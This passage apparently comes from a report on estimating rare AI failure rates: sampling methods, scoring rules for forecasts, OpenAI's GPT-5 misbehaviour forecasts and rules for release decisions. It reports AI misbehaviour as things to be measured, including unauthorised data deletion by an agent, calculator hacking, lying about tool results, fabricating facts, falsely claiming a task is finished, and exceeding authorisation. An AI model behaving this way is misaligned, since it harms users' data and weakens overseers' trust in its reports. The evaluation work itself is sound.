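| Subject of the request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
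| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

The figures in the last column are more reliable, because Angell and colleagues also drew plain samples for the worst rewordings and found harmful replies about as often as predicted. Nobody can check the estimate of 5 in a trillion this way, since even ten thousand plain samples without a failure would rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. The original model may be that safe with the original wording, or the estimate may be too low because the altered model failed in ways the original rarely does and missed the original's more likely failures.

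An estimate of exactly zero can't be right under the sampling that Angell and colleagues used, because every sequence of tokens has some probability, however small. A zero usually means the sample contained no failures, so an evaluator should report it as a failed estimate, not a rate.

### Finding the inputs that fail

Importance sampling also works on inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to school-level maths problems. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or ten failures in a million. They wrote nine problem templates, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers, and estimated how often a model would get a random version wrong.

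The errors clustered around particular values in the problems. On one template, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made about 82% of its errors when one fraction in the problem was 2/7. On another, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors came from problems with one cup of water, often because the model needlessly converted cups to teaspoons.

The method of Kim and colleagues, called the cross-entropy method, uses this pattern. It first samples every version of a problem equally often. After each of ten rounds, it raises the sampling probability of the names and numbers that appeared in failures. It then weights each failure by its original sampling probability divided by its new one. The original distribution makes up 10% to 50% of the final one. With a 10% share, no weight can exceed 10, so a single unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate as the emptied archive did.

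The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, but most were below 10. That figure also depended on the definition of failure. Kim and colleagues had the model answer each problem several times and counted a failure when the majority answer was wrong. The saving was a factor of 156 with 16 answers per problem but only 1.06 with four. A majority vote removes random slips and leaves the model's consistent errors, which are the easiest to find by changing the inputs.

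The reported savings are probably somewhat larger than an evaluator would get on a new model. Kim and colleagues report only settings whose 99% confidence intervals contained the reference rate about 99% of the time, and take the best of those. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't select settings this way.

The method has not been shown to work at five nines, despite the paper's title. On one template, the three models' estimated failure rates were between 254 and 614 in a million, a real difference between models that all score above 99.9%. For models with no failures in a million trials, Kim and colleagues use the ordinary upper confidence bound, which is 5.3 in a million at their confidence level. The search also needs some failures to update its sampling distribution. At a rate of one in a million, ten rounds of 100,000 inputs have a 37% chance of containing none, in which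 case the distribution never changes.

This method would work for the "temp" folder case once a failure had been found, because one folder name causes all the deletions. It would not help with an agent that fails at random, whatever the task.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of commoner ones. It needs a score S that rises as a case gets closer to failure, with failure at S ≥ τ. For levels L₁ < L₂ < … < τ, the probability of failure is

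For increasing levels L₁ < L₂ < … < τ, the probability that S reaches τ is P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ given S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ τ given that S has reached the level before τ).

A one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a probability of 0.1 given the step before. An evaluator might draw 1,000 cases, keep the 100 with the highest scores, and copy them until there are 1,000 again. A random procedure then changes each copy slightly, rejecting any change that takes its score below the lowest of the 100 kept. The evaluator repeats this until that lowest score reaches τ, then multiplies the fractions kept at each step to estimate the probability.

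If the changed copies were independent of each other, 5,400 cases at each of the six steps would give a standard error of 10%, using 32,400 cases in total instead of 100 million. In practice, the copies remain related to the cases they came from, so the true error is larger.

Such a score is hard to define for language models, because an unauthorised deletion either happens or doesn't. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by studying a simpler event, also studied by Wu and Hilton, in which the model picks a particular target token. Before a model picks a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. In their setting, the model always picks the token with the highest logit. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest of the others, so a score just below zero is a near miss. This score covers only one token, while a deletion depends on many tokens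 in sequence.

The procedure also varies the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, instead of its input text. Activations can change by small amounts, while replacing even one word can change the score abruptly. The procedure fits a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce and uses it to keep the changed activations realistic.

Parulekar and Liu tested splitting on models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton's methods of searching for inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. Another of their methods, which recombines parts of activations as if they were independent, tended to give estimates that were too high. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. The best method depended on how heavily the loss function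 penalised underestimates.

Some of the estimates from splitting were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu traced to a poor fit in the tail of the activation distribution. An extreme activation may also not correspond to any possible input, in which case the method counts failures that could never happen. The rarest rates are also hard to check, because the reference figures came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times. Parulekar and Liu treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a guarantee of safety.

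### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling also copies promising cases, but it works on partly written replies and uses only the original model. It began as a method for simulating proteins, and Liu, Didier and colleagues brought it to language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026).

Suppose an evaluator starts 100 replies, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, 98 look harmless and 2 look as if they could turn harmful. The evaluator resamples each group to 50 replies without changing the group's total weight, so the harmless-looking replies weigh 0.0196 each and the suspicious ones 0.0004 each. The original model then continues all 100 replies. The evaluator would normally regroup them at regular intervals, but if five suspicious replies and no others end in failure after just this one regrouping, the estimated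 failure rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the evaluator groups the replies, though poor grouping makes it noisier. They got the best results when they grouped replies by the model's activations early in generation and by a harm score later, because the first few words of a reply rarely show whether it will become harmful.

They tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, estimating how often a given opening would lead to a toxic story. The reference rate was 1.24 in 100,000, and each run used 14,336 samples. The last column gives the number of plain samples needed to match one sample from each method. The entry for Angell and colleagues' method is calculated from the spread between runs.

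| Method | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero | Worth in plain samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, harm score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random grouping | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.2 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.6 |

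Liu and colleagues emphasise that their estimates, averaged over dozens of runs, are close to the reference, but an evaluator would normally have only one run. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was about one and a half times the estimate. The reference rests on only 13 toxic stories, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. The spread between runs is better evidence than closeness to this reference, and it shows a modest, roughly twofold gain over plain sampling. Angell and colleagues' method did worse than plain sampling in this test, although it gave a 10- to 20-fold saving in their own. The two tests used different models and events, and researchers don't always tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

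Weighted ensemble sampling has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity cut-off after sampling, which made the event more than six times as common. Estimates from the reused weighted ensemble samples were off by 1% to 14%, while those from Angell and colleagues' method were 58% too low. A model tuned to produce the worst failures may rarely produce milder ones. A company that might later count recoverable deletions as failures would therefore do better to sample from the original agent.

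### Extrapolating from a model that fails often

Developers often have a version of a model with less safety training, in which the failure is common. Pernice and Aranguri blend the token probabilities of such a version with those of the original model. They measure the failure rate at several blends and extrapolate to the original. In their experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate changed roughly linearly with the proportions of the blend once the rate was below 50%.

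In a hypothetical example, blends containing 50%, 60% and 70% of the original model fail in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of replies. Each additional 10 percentage points divides the failure rate by ten, so extending this trend to 100% gives an estimate of one failure per million replies for the original model. If each step after 70% actually divided the rate by only five, the original model would fail eight times per million replies.

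Pernice and Aranguri report that their method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling on Qwen 3 4B, a small model. They took harmful requests that produced no harmful reply in 100 attempts and tried to separate those that would produce at least one in 100,000 attempts from those that would not. They measured this separation with AUROC, which depends only on ranking and would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The result supports using the method to decide which requests need more testing, but it doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate.

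The method also outperformed importance sampling in this test, but that baseline sampled directly from the less safe model, without the tuning Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights even.

Stopping at the first blend with no failures probably biases the estimates upward. A blend with a true rate of 0.3% enters the fit only if it fails at least once, and with 100 replies its measured rate is then at least 1%. Including such points makes the line too flat.

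### What to report with the estimate

The methods differ in the access they need and in how they go wrong.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over replies (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | The altered model fails in the same ways as the original | A few weights dominate, or the estimate is zero |
| Importance sampling over inputs (Kim and colleagues) | Ability to send inputs and grade replies, and a known input distribution | A few features of the inputs cause most failures | The search finds no failures, or repeated searches settle on different inputs |
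| Multilevel splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Activations and the model's output layer | The fitted distribution is right in the tail | The estimate changes with the fitted distribution |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Ability to pause and continue replies, and activations for the best version | The groups separate replies by their chance of failing | Many runs give zero, or runs disagree widely |
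| Extrapolation (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token probabilities from both models | The straight line continues to the original model | The points curve, or dropping one changes the estimate greatly |

For any method that uses weights, the report should include the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted failures that would be about as informative as the weighted ones observed. It is usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the first importance-sampling example, the 400 failures have an effective sample size of 357. In the second, when one emptied archive appears among 400 direct deletions, it is 1.02, because that run determines almost the whole estimate. The relative standard error is roughly one over the square root of the effective sample size, so when the effective sample size is near 1, the standard error is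 about as large as the estimate.

Effective sample size should be calculated from the failures only. In Liu and colleagues' test, random grouping had the highest effective sample size of any method, at 4,085, but 91.2% of its runs gave an estimate of zero. Only 14 of its 14,336 samples (about 0.1%) were toxic, so nearly all of the 4,085 must represent harmless stories.

Even a correctly calculated effective sample size can't reveal a kind of failure that never appeared. In the second example, the 90% of cases with no emptied archive have 400 equally weighted failures, so the effective sample size is also 400, yet the estimate is ten times too low. More runs of the same altered agent may not expose the problem, because most of them will give the same wrong answer. The evaluator should repeat the estimate with a differently altered agent, which might empty the archive more often. If the two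 estimates differ tenfold, at least one is wrong.

Someone should also read the failures with the largest weights. In the first example, a harmless run has a weight of about 1.7, because the original agent behaves harmlessly more often than the altered one. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000, the estimate rises from 1 in a million to about 1,700 in a million.

The report should give the result of every independent run, including estimates of zero, because omitting the zeros would raise the average. It should also compare the estimate with any plain sampling data available. The company's 300,000 tasks without a deletion rule out rates above about 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, so an estimate of 5 in 100,000 for the same tasks would point to a fault in the method or the grader.

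## Checking estimated rates against what happened

After the clerical agent's first month in use, the company can compare its estimated deletion rate with the deletions customers suffered. Williams and colleagues want such comparisons to become routine, and describe good safety evaluations as "forecasts with post-release scorecards". But scoring a forecast requires a measure of error, and different measures can favour different estimates.

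### Five measures of the same two errors

Suppose the agent's true rate of deleting data is one in a million tasks, and it deletes data in exactly 10 of the month's 10 million tasks. One estimate put the rate at 10 in a million, ten times too high, and another put it at 0.1 in a million, ten times too low. In the formulas below, p is the true rate, q is the estimate, and K is the number of failures in N trials.

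| Measure | Formula | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, in trillionths | (q − p)² | 81 | 0.81 |
| Squared log error, in powers of ten | (log q − log p)² | 1 | 1 |
| Multiplicative error | the larger of q/p and p/q | 10 | 10 |
| Binomial negative log-likelihood, above its value for the true rate | −[K ln q + (N − K) ln(1 − q)] | 67 | 14 |
| Itakura-Saito loss | p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

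By squared error, the high estimate is 100 times worse than the low one. The low estimate scores 0.81, and an estimate of zero would score 1. Squared error therefore barely distinguishes a tenfold underestimate from a claim that the agent never deletes anything.

Squared log error and multiplicative error treat the two estimates as equally bad, because both are wrong by the same factor.

The binomial negative log-likelihood measures how surprising the observed count would be if the estimate were right. At an estimated rate of 10 in a million, the company should expect 100 deletions, and the chance of exactly ten is about 10⁻³⁰. At 0.1 in a million, it should expect one, and the chance of exactly ten is about 10⁻⁷. The overestimate therefore gets a penalty almost five times as large. The Itakura-Saito loss instead penalizes the underestimate more.

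A company that keeps staff on call to restore deleted data might accept the first ordering, since an overestimate means paying staff for idle time. A clinic deciding whether to trust the agent with its only copy of patient records would want the second.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule scores probability estimates so that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

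Suppose an evaluator thinks the agent's rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 in a million. The chance that the next task causes a deletion is the average, 5.05 in a million, or about 50 deletions a month. Forecasting that average minimizes the expected squared error, binomial negative log-likelihood and Itakura-Saito loss. Expected squared log error and multiplicative error are lowest for a forecast of 1 in a million, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, so an evaluator judged by either of them would do best to forecast 10 deletions a month while expecting about 50.

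Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura-Saito loss partly because it is proper. It also depends only on the ratio of the true rate to the estimate, so the most common events don't dominate the average. They also reported squared log error, which isn't proper, and found qualitatively identical results.

The Itakura-Saito loss becomes infinite when the estimate is zero, and several of Wu and Hilton's methods often gave zeros. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with the formula axᶜ + b before scoring them, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss. Parulekar and Liu object that this adjustment uses the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice. A method could therefore look better in the comparison than it would be in use.

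### A loss with an adjustable penalty for underestimates

Parulekar and Liu's alternative is the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true rate p and an estimate q, it is

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The integral adds up a penalty at every rate t between the true rate and the estimate. The penalty is the distance from t to the true rate, multiplied by a weight, (t + ε)^(−α), which grows as t approaches zero. Underestimates cover rates closer to zero, so a larger α penalizes them more heavily relative to overestimates. The small constant ε keeps the weight finite at zero, which keeps the loss finite too.

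When ε is zero, the formula includes several familiar losses. The last column, calculated from the formula, gives the penalty for a tenfold underestimate divided by the penalty for a tenfold overestimate.

| α | Equivalent loss | Underestimate's penalty relative to overestimate's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Squared error (halved) | 0.01 |
| 1 | Binomial negative log-likelihood, when rates are small | 0.21 |
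| 1.5 | None of the above, but symmetric | 1 |
| 2 | Itakura-Saito | 4.8 |
| 3 | None of the above | 100 |

An evaluator can therefore choose α by judging how much worse one mistake would be than the other. If missing a tenfold higher deletion rate would be about five times as bad as a tenfold false alarm, α should be about 2.

Parulekar and Liu multiply each event's loss by p^(α − 2 − γ) before averaging over events of very different rarity. With γ = 0, a tenfold error counts about the same for a one-in-a-billion event as for a one-in-100,000 event. With γ = 1, it counts ten times as much for an event that is ten times rarer.

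They argue that these weights can't give anyone a reason to misreport, because the weights don't depend on the estimate. This is right when the true rate is fixed and known. But an evaluator who is unsure of the rate can gain by reporting a rate below their mean estimate, because most settings give extra weight to the cases where the rate turns out to be low. For the evaluator torn between 0.1 and 10 in a million, the expected weighted loss at α = 1.5 is lowest for a report of 1 in a million, as it is with squared log error. At α = 2 and γ = 0, the weights are all equal, and the best report is again 5.05 in a million.

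When α is very high, the loss can penalize a twofold underestimate more than a useless alarm, which makes it a poor way to compare estimates, even for a very cautious evaluator. Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 3 to 6 for a catastrophic-risk audit, where many false alarms are acceptable. At α = 3, an estimate of 100% for a one-in-a-million event gets the same penalty as an estimate of half the true rate. At α = 6, the estimate of 100% gets a much smaller penalty.

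The penalty for an estimate of zero is finite but depends heavily on ε. At α = 1.5 and a true rate of one in a million, an estimate of zero has a weighted loss of about 1,065 with the ε Parulekar and Liu used, compared with about 3 for a tenfold underestimate. Making ε ten times larger reduces the loss for zero to about 334. The ranking of methods that often return zero can therefore change with ε, although the comparison below was stable over a wide range of values.

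### How the penalty changes the better estimator

Parulekar and Liu compared their multilevel splitting method with Wu and Hilton's recombination method, which tends to overestimate. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) over eight types of input, with γ set to zero.

| Model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Recombination, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | Recombination, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
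| One layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| Two layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| Four layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

At the symmetric setting, splitting is better on two models and about level with recombination on the two-layer one. At α = 2, with the same estimates, recombination is better on all three, because it tends to overestimate and this setting penalizes underestimates heavily.

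A few very low estimates are enough to cause this reversal. On the two-layer model at α = 2, one of the eight input types, strings of hexadecimal characters, accounts for about 93% of splitting's total loss.

Which method did better also depended on rarity. At the symmetric setting, splitting did better on every group of tokens rarer than about one in two million, but in the two larger models recombination did better on more common tokens. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the least reliable reference rates, splitting was no longer consistently better. They conclude that evaluators should choose an estimator based on its intended use. That seems right, provided the evaluator chooses the loss before seeing which method does better under it.

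### OpenAI's forecasts for its GPT-5 models

The best public test of such forecasts on a widely used product comes from OpenAI. Williams and colleagues used deployment simulation, in which a new model continues recent real conversations, to predict rates for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as extremism, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as making up facts or lying about a tool's results. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

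Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The previous-rate baseline assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. The stress-test baseline uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts and covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. To turn a stress-test result into a rate, they fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and for extremism all three stress-test results were zero.

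For a release decision, it may be enough to know whether a failure will become more or less common. In the nine shared categories, failure rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the stress test in 7. Three of the stress test's six misses were on extremism, where it found no failures before or after the change and so made no prediction. Nobody can know in advance which rates will change that much, and over all 27 changes the two methods were closer, with 20 correct for the simulation and 16 for the stress test. Only four of the 13 larger changes came with GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team made its forecasts without seeing the outcomes.

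### What happened to the hypotheses

Williams and colleagues preregistered their GPT-5.4 test, meaning that they filed their predictions and statistical tests before looking at the results. They predicted that the simulation would beat the previous-rate baseline and that it would beat the stress-test baseline, both on average binomial negative log-likelihood. (A further hypothesis concerned new kinds of misbehaviour.)

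The team filed its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. They then found two mistakes. An error in their code had made the stress-test baseline too weak, and someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse. Correcting both mistakes made the simulation compare less favorably with the baselines.

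| Version | Beat the previous rate | p-value | Beat the stress test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories | 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If neither method were better, each category's difference in score would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Nine categories have 512 possible combinations of signs, and 24 of them favour the simulation at least as strongly as the corrected result does, so the p-value for that result is 24/512, or 0.047.

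The results did not support the prediction that the simulation would beat the previous rate at any stage. After the last corrections, the simulation did beat the stress test at the usual 5% level, but Williams and colleagues say this result should not count as confirmatory because they made those corrections after seeing the outcomes. Publishing all three versions lets readers see how much the result depended on two clerical and coding errors.

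The previous rate tended to be the better estimate when rates changed little. By multiplicative error, the simulation was closer than the previous rate in only three of the nine categories whose rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the 11 whose rates changed more. An evaluator might therefore start from the previous rate and use the simulation to look for signs of a large change.

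### The 21-fold error

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was about 21 times as common as predicted. GPT-5.2's rate was about a third of the measured rate, so using it as the forecast would have been much closer.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment, so any remaining difference from the measured rate had to come from the simulated environment. They then measured the effect of using older conversations by comparing this run with the original forecast, which had used GPT-5.2's conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the forecast would have been off by at most a factor of about 2.5 in any category.

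They suspect the main fault was generating the simulated replies with different software from the live product's, and say they have since fixed this. The explanation is plausible, but the repaired version needs its own forecast test. The 21-fold error was in the dangerous direction, and readers could not have detected it from the forecast alone.

The measured rate for a category often varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the product. A forecast that is accurate for one two-week period could therefore be quite wrong for the next.

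### Common failures dominate the average

The negative log-likelihood that Williams and colleagues used for their hypotheses gives very little weight to rare failures. This argument is an independent reading of their category table, and they do not make it themselves. In the table below, the penalty is how far a forecast's negative log-likelihood per 100,000 replies exceeds that of a perfect forecast, calculated from the published rates. The last column is the simulation's penalty minus the previous-rate baseline's, so a negative number favours the simulation.

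| Category | Measured per 100,000 | Forecast per 100,000 | Forecast too low by a factor of | Penalty | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 2.5 | 105 | +99.6 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 1.04 | 0.2 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 21 | 73 | +57.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | −6.0 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1.4 |

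The extremism forecast was wrong by a larger factor than the forecast for fabricated facts, but its penalty is about a fortieth as large. The extremism penalty is even smaller than the penalty for hate, where the forecast was too low by a factor of only 1.6. In the comparison with the baseline, fabricated facts and lying about tools each count more than 70 times as much as extremism.

Together with calculator hacking, these two categories account for about 81% of the total absolute difference in score, while all 11 kinds of disallowed content account for 7%. The average would have favoured the simulation if fabricated facts alone had been left out. The hypothesis therefore failed mostly because of a few common kinds of dishonesty, and its failure gives almost no evidence about whether the simulation can forecast extremism.

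This happens because, for a given multiplicative error, the penalty is proportional to the true rate. Suppose the company forecasts the rates of two failures of its agent: archiving the wrong version of a file (true rate 1 in 50) and deleting customers' data (true rate 1 in a million). Overestimating the archiving rate by 10% would add more than 25 times as much to the score as underestimating the deletion rate by a factor of 100. An average benchmark score has the same compensation problem.

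The measure is still well justified as a statistical test. It is proper, it follows directly from how the failures were sampled, and it gives little weight to categories with little evidence, such as extremism, where the forecast probably rests on only about two flagged replies. But the amount of evidence about a failure is a bad guide to how much it matters.

Williams and colleagues also report multiplicative error, because they care more about forecasts being off by a large factor, which changes how much harm to expect, than about absolute differences. They still used the likelihood to test their hypotheses, because multiplicative error doesn't lend itself to statistical testing. The extremism forecast has the second-worst multiplicative error of the 20, after calculator hacking.

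Multiplicative error does not show whether a forecast was too high or too low. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. The largest overestimate was a factor of about 1.5. A developer who published only the average factor would leave out the direction of the errors, which is the fact most relevant to a release decision. Developers should report forecasts for rare failures by category, next to the measured rates, with the underestimates easy to see.

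### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 public WildChat conversations for each of three GPT-5 models. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is better than one might expect, given that WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024. WildChat was less useful for ranking models. It correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a category only 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

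*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the measured rate. For six categories related to agents' work, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so failures that arise in long tasks had little chance to appear. A company with an agent like the clerical one would therefore learn little from such data.

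Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a grader can hardly tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing that it had any.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies by how often a grader found anything wrong with their replies. Eleven of these models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking high-stakes misbehaviour in invented conversations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). This might mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations predicts its behaviour when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common faults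 such as made-up facts and poor judgment about refusals drive both rankings, but they don't know which explanation is right. The cautious explanation fits the way averages usually behave, and 10,000 prompts per model were too few to measure a one-in-a-million failure in any case.

### When there is nothing to check against

A simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Checking a forecast of such a failure after release is just as hard, because a sample of 700,000 conversations, like the one from GPT-5.4, would contain no such failure about 93% of the time.

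When a sample of N trials contains no failures, the lowest forecast gets the best score, because the binomial negative log-likelihood is approximately Nq, which shrinks as the estimate q shrinks. If the true rate were one in 10 million, a forecast of one in 100 million would score better than the correct forecast, and a forecast of zero would get a perfect score. This can happen even with a proper score, because the true rate is guaranteed the best score only on average over many repetitions, including the rare ones in which the failure occurs and the forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty. An evaluator who has seen no failures therefore shouldn't use the score to choose between forecasts.

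If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, evaluators would need a sample of 100 million to expect ten failures. The alternative is to test the forecasting method on more common failures and assume that it works as well on rarer ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct for the skew, as importance sampling does. They add that this would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability if the model has no occasion to use that ability in people's old conversations.

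## Combining the measures into one judgment

Suppose a company has to decide which of two versions of its agent, A or B, to release, and the failure it fears is too rare to count before release and often too rare to check afterwards. On a benchmark of 1,000 clerical tasks, A scores 99.2% and B scores 98.7%. Neither deleted customer data without authorisation in 300,000 representative tasks. The company also wrote 200 deliberately difficult tasks and ran each one 1,000 times with each version. On its worst task, A deleted data without authorisation in 400 of 1,000 runs, so its elicitation probability there is about 0.4. On its own worst task, B did so in 2 of 1,000 runs, or about 0.002.

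A customer would choose A based on the benchmark alone, but would have no reason to prefer either based only on the 300,000 clean tasks.

### A small set of measures

Five measures cover most of what an evaluator can learn about a rare failure.

| Measure | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on representative inputs, with its upper confidence bound | How many failures to expect in use | Whether a few inputs cause them all |
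| Worst-query risk or behaviour frequency | Whether there is a particular input to repair, or for an attacker to exploit | How often customers send that input |
| Counts of failures at each severity level | How much harm the failures do | Almost everything, if the counts are zero |
| Stress-test result | Whether the failure can happen at all, and whether a repair worked | The failure rate in use |
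| The grader's recall and false positive rate | How far to trust the other four | Errors on kinds of output outside the grader's own test |

Several other statistics add little to these. An evaluator can calculate aggregate risk from the failure rate and the exposure if each input runs once, and expected loss from the counts by severity once someone has put a value on each severity level. A tail average adds nothing to the expected loss unless the fraction of cases it covers is smaller than the failure rate. Worst-query risk and behaviour frequency both come from the same elicitation probabilities, so an evaluator who publishes those probabilities needs to report only one of the two. The benchmark score is worth keeping, but only as a measure of common errors.

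Agreement among the five measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same grader usually scores the first four. If that grader misses deletions inside an archiving step, the failure rate, the worst-query risk and the stress-test result will all be too low.

### Five ways to combine them

The company could take a weighted average. Suppose it scores each candidate's worst task as 100 minus the percentage of runs that failed, which gives A 60 and B 99.8. With a weight of 90% on the benchmark and 10% on the worst task, B wins by 98.8 to 95.3. But the company could also score the share of difficult tasks that failed in no more than 1% of runs. If A's worst task is the only one it fails more often than that, A gets 99.5 and B gets 100. With the same weights, A wins by 99.2 to 98.8, because its half-point lead on the benchmark offsets a task on which it destroys data in 40% of runs. This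 is compensation again, and careful weighting doesn't prevent it, because the result also depends on how the company converts each finding into a score.

With a gate, a good benchmark score can't offset a high failure rate. If no tested task may fail in more than 1% of runs, A is rejected whatever its benchmark score. OpenAI appears to have made a decision of this kind in September 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what kind of work it had done. The weakness of a gate is that it treats a task that fails in 1.1% of runs the same as one that fails in 40%.

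Judging each candidate by its worst component also stops a high score on one component from making up for a low score on another, but it needs a common scale, just as the average does. It also puts thoroughly tested candidates at a disadvantage, because the lowest score tends to fall as more components are measured. If five components are equally good and each score has a random error of two points, the lowest of the five will be about 2.3 points too low on average.

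With ordered priorities, the company compares candidates on the most important measure and uses the next one only to break ties. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark of more than a thousand adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons and terrorism, similarly ranks models by the harmfulness of their replies and prints their rate of refusing harmless requests in parentheses. A model that refused everything would top the ranking, but readers would see from the figure in parentheses that it also refused every harmless request.

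Exact ties are rare, so the company needs a margin within which it treats two results as equal. However, a margin can make the comparisons circular. Suppose worst-task failure rates within one percentage point count as equal, and the benchmark breaks ties. Candidate X has a failure rate of 0.1% and a benchmark score of 98.0, Y has 0.9% and 98.5, and Z has 1.7% and 99.0. Then Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. Fixed bands, such as 0–1% and 1–2%, avoid this problem, but they can separate two candidates with nearly identical failure rates.

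The last approach is an explicit risk model, which multiplies exposure, failure rate and average loss per failure. This gives an expected loss, which can still hide a rare disaster behind many small losses. But readers can see every factor, replace the ones they doubt and check the arithmetic. For Claude 3 Haiku, for example, a table by Yu and colleagues gives about 11.5 harmful replies per 1,000 queries for violence and extremism and 1.2 for sexual content. Calculating these rates from the refusal rates and query shares in the same table gives about 1.5 and 9. The two categories' refusal rates and results seem to have been swapped, which readers could not have noticed in an index that showed only the total.

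A gate is the best of the five rules for irreversible harms, because no number of correctly merged records makes up for a clinic's lost files. A risk model, or even an average, is a reasonable way to compare the candidates that pass the gate, since the company would accept trading the remaining failures against each other.

### The cost of several gates

A sound system can fail a check through bad luck. If each of five independent checks wrongly stops a sound system 5% of the time, at least one will stop it about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95^5). With ten checks, this rises to about 40%. Checks that share trials or a grader tend to fail together, which usually brings the overall rate of false stops closer to 5%.

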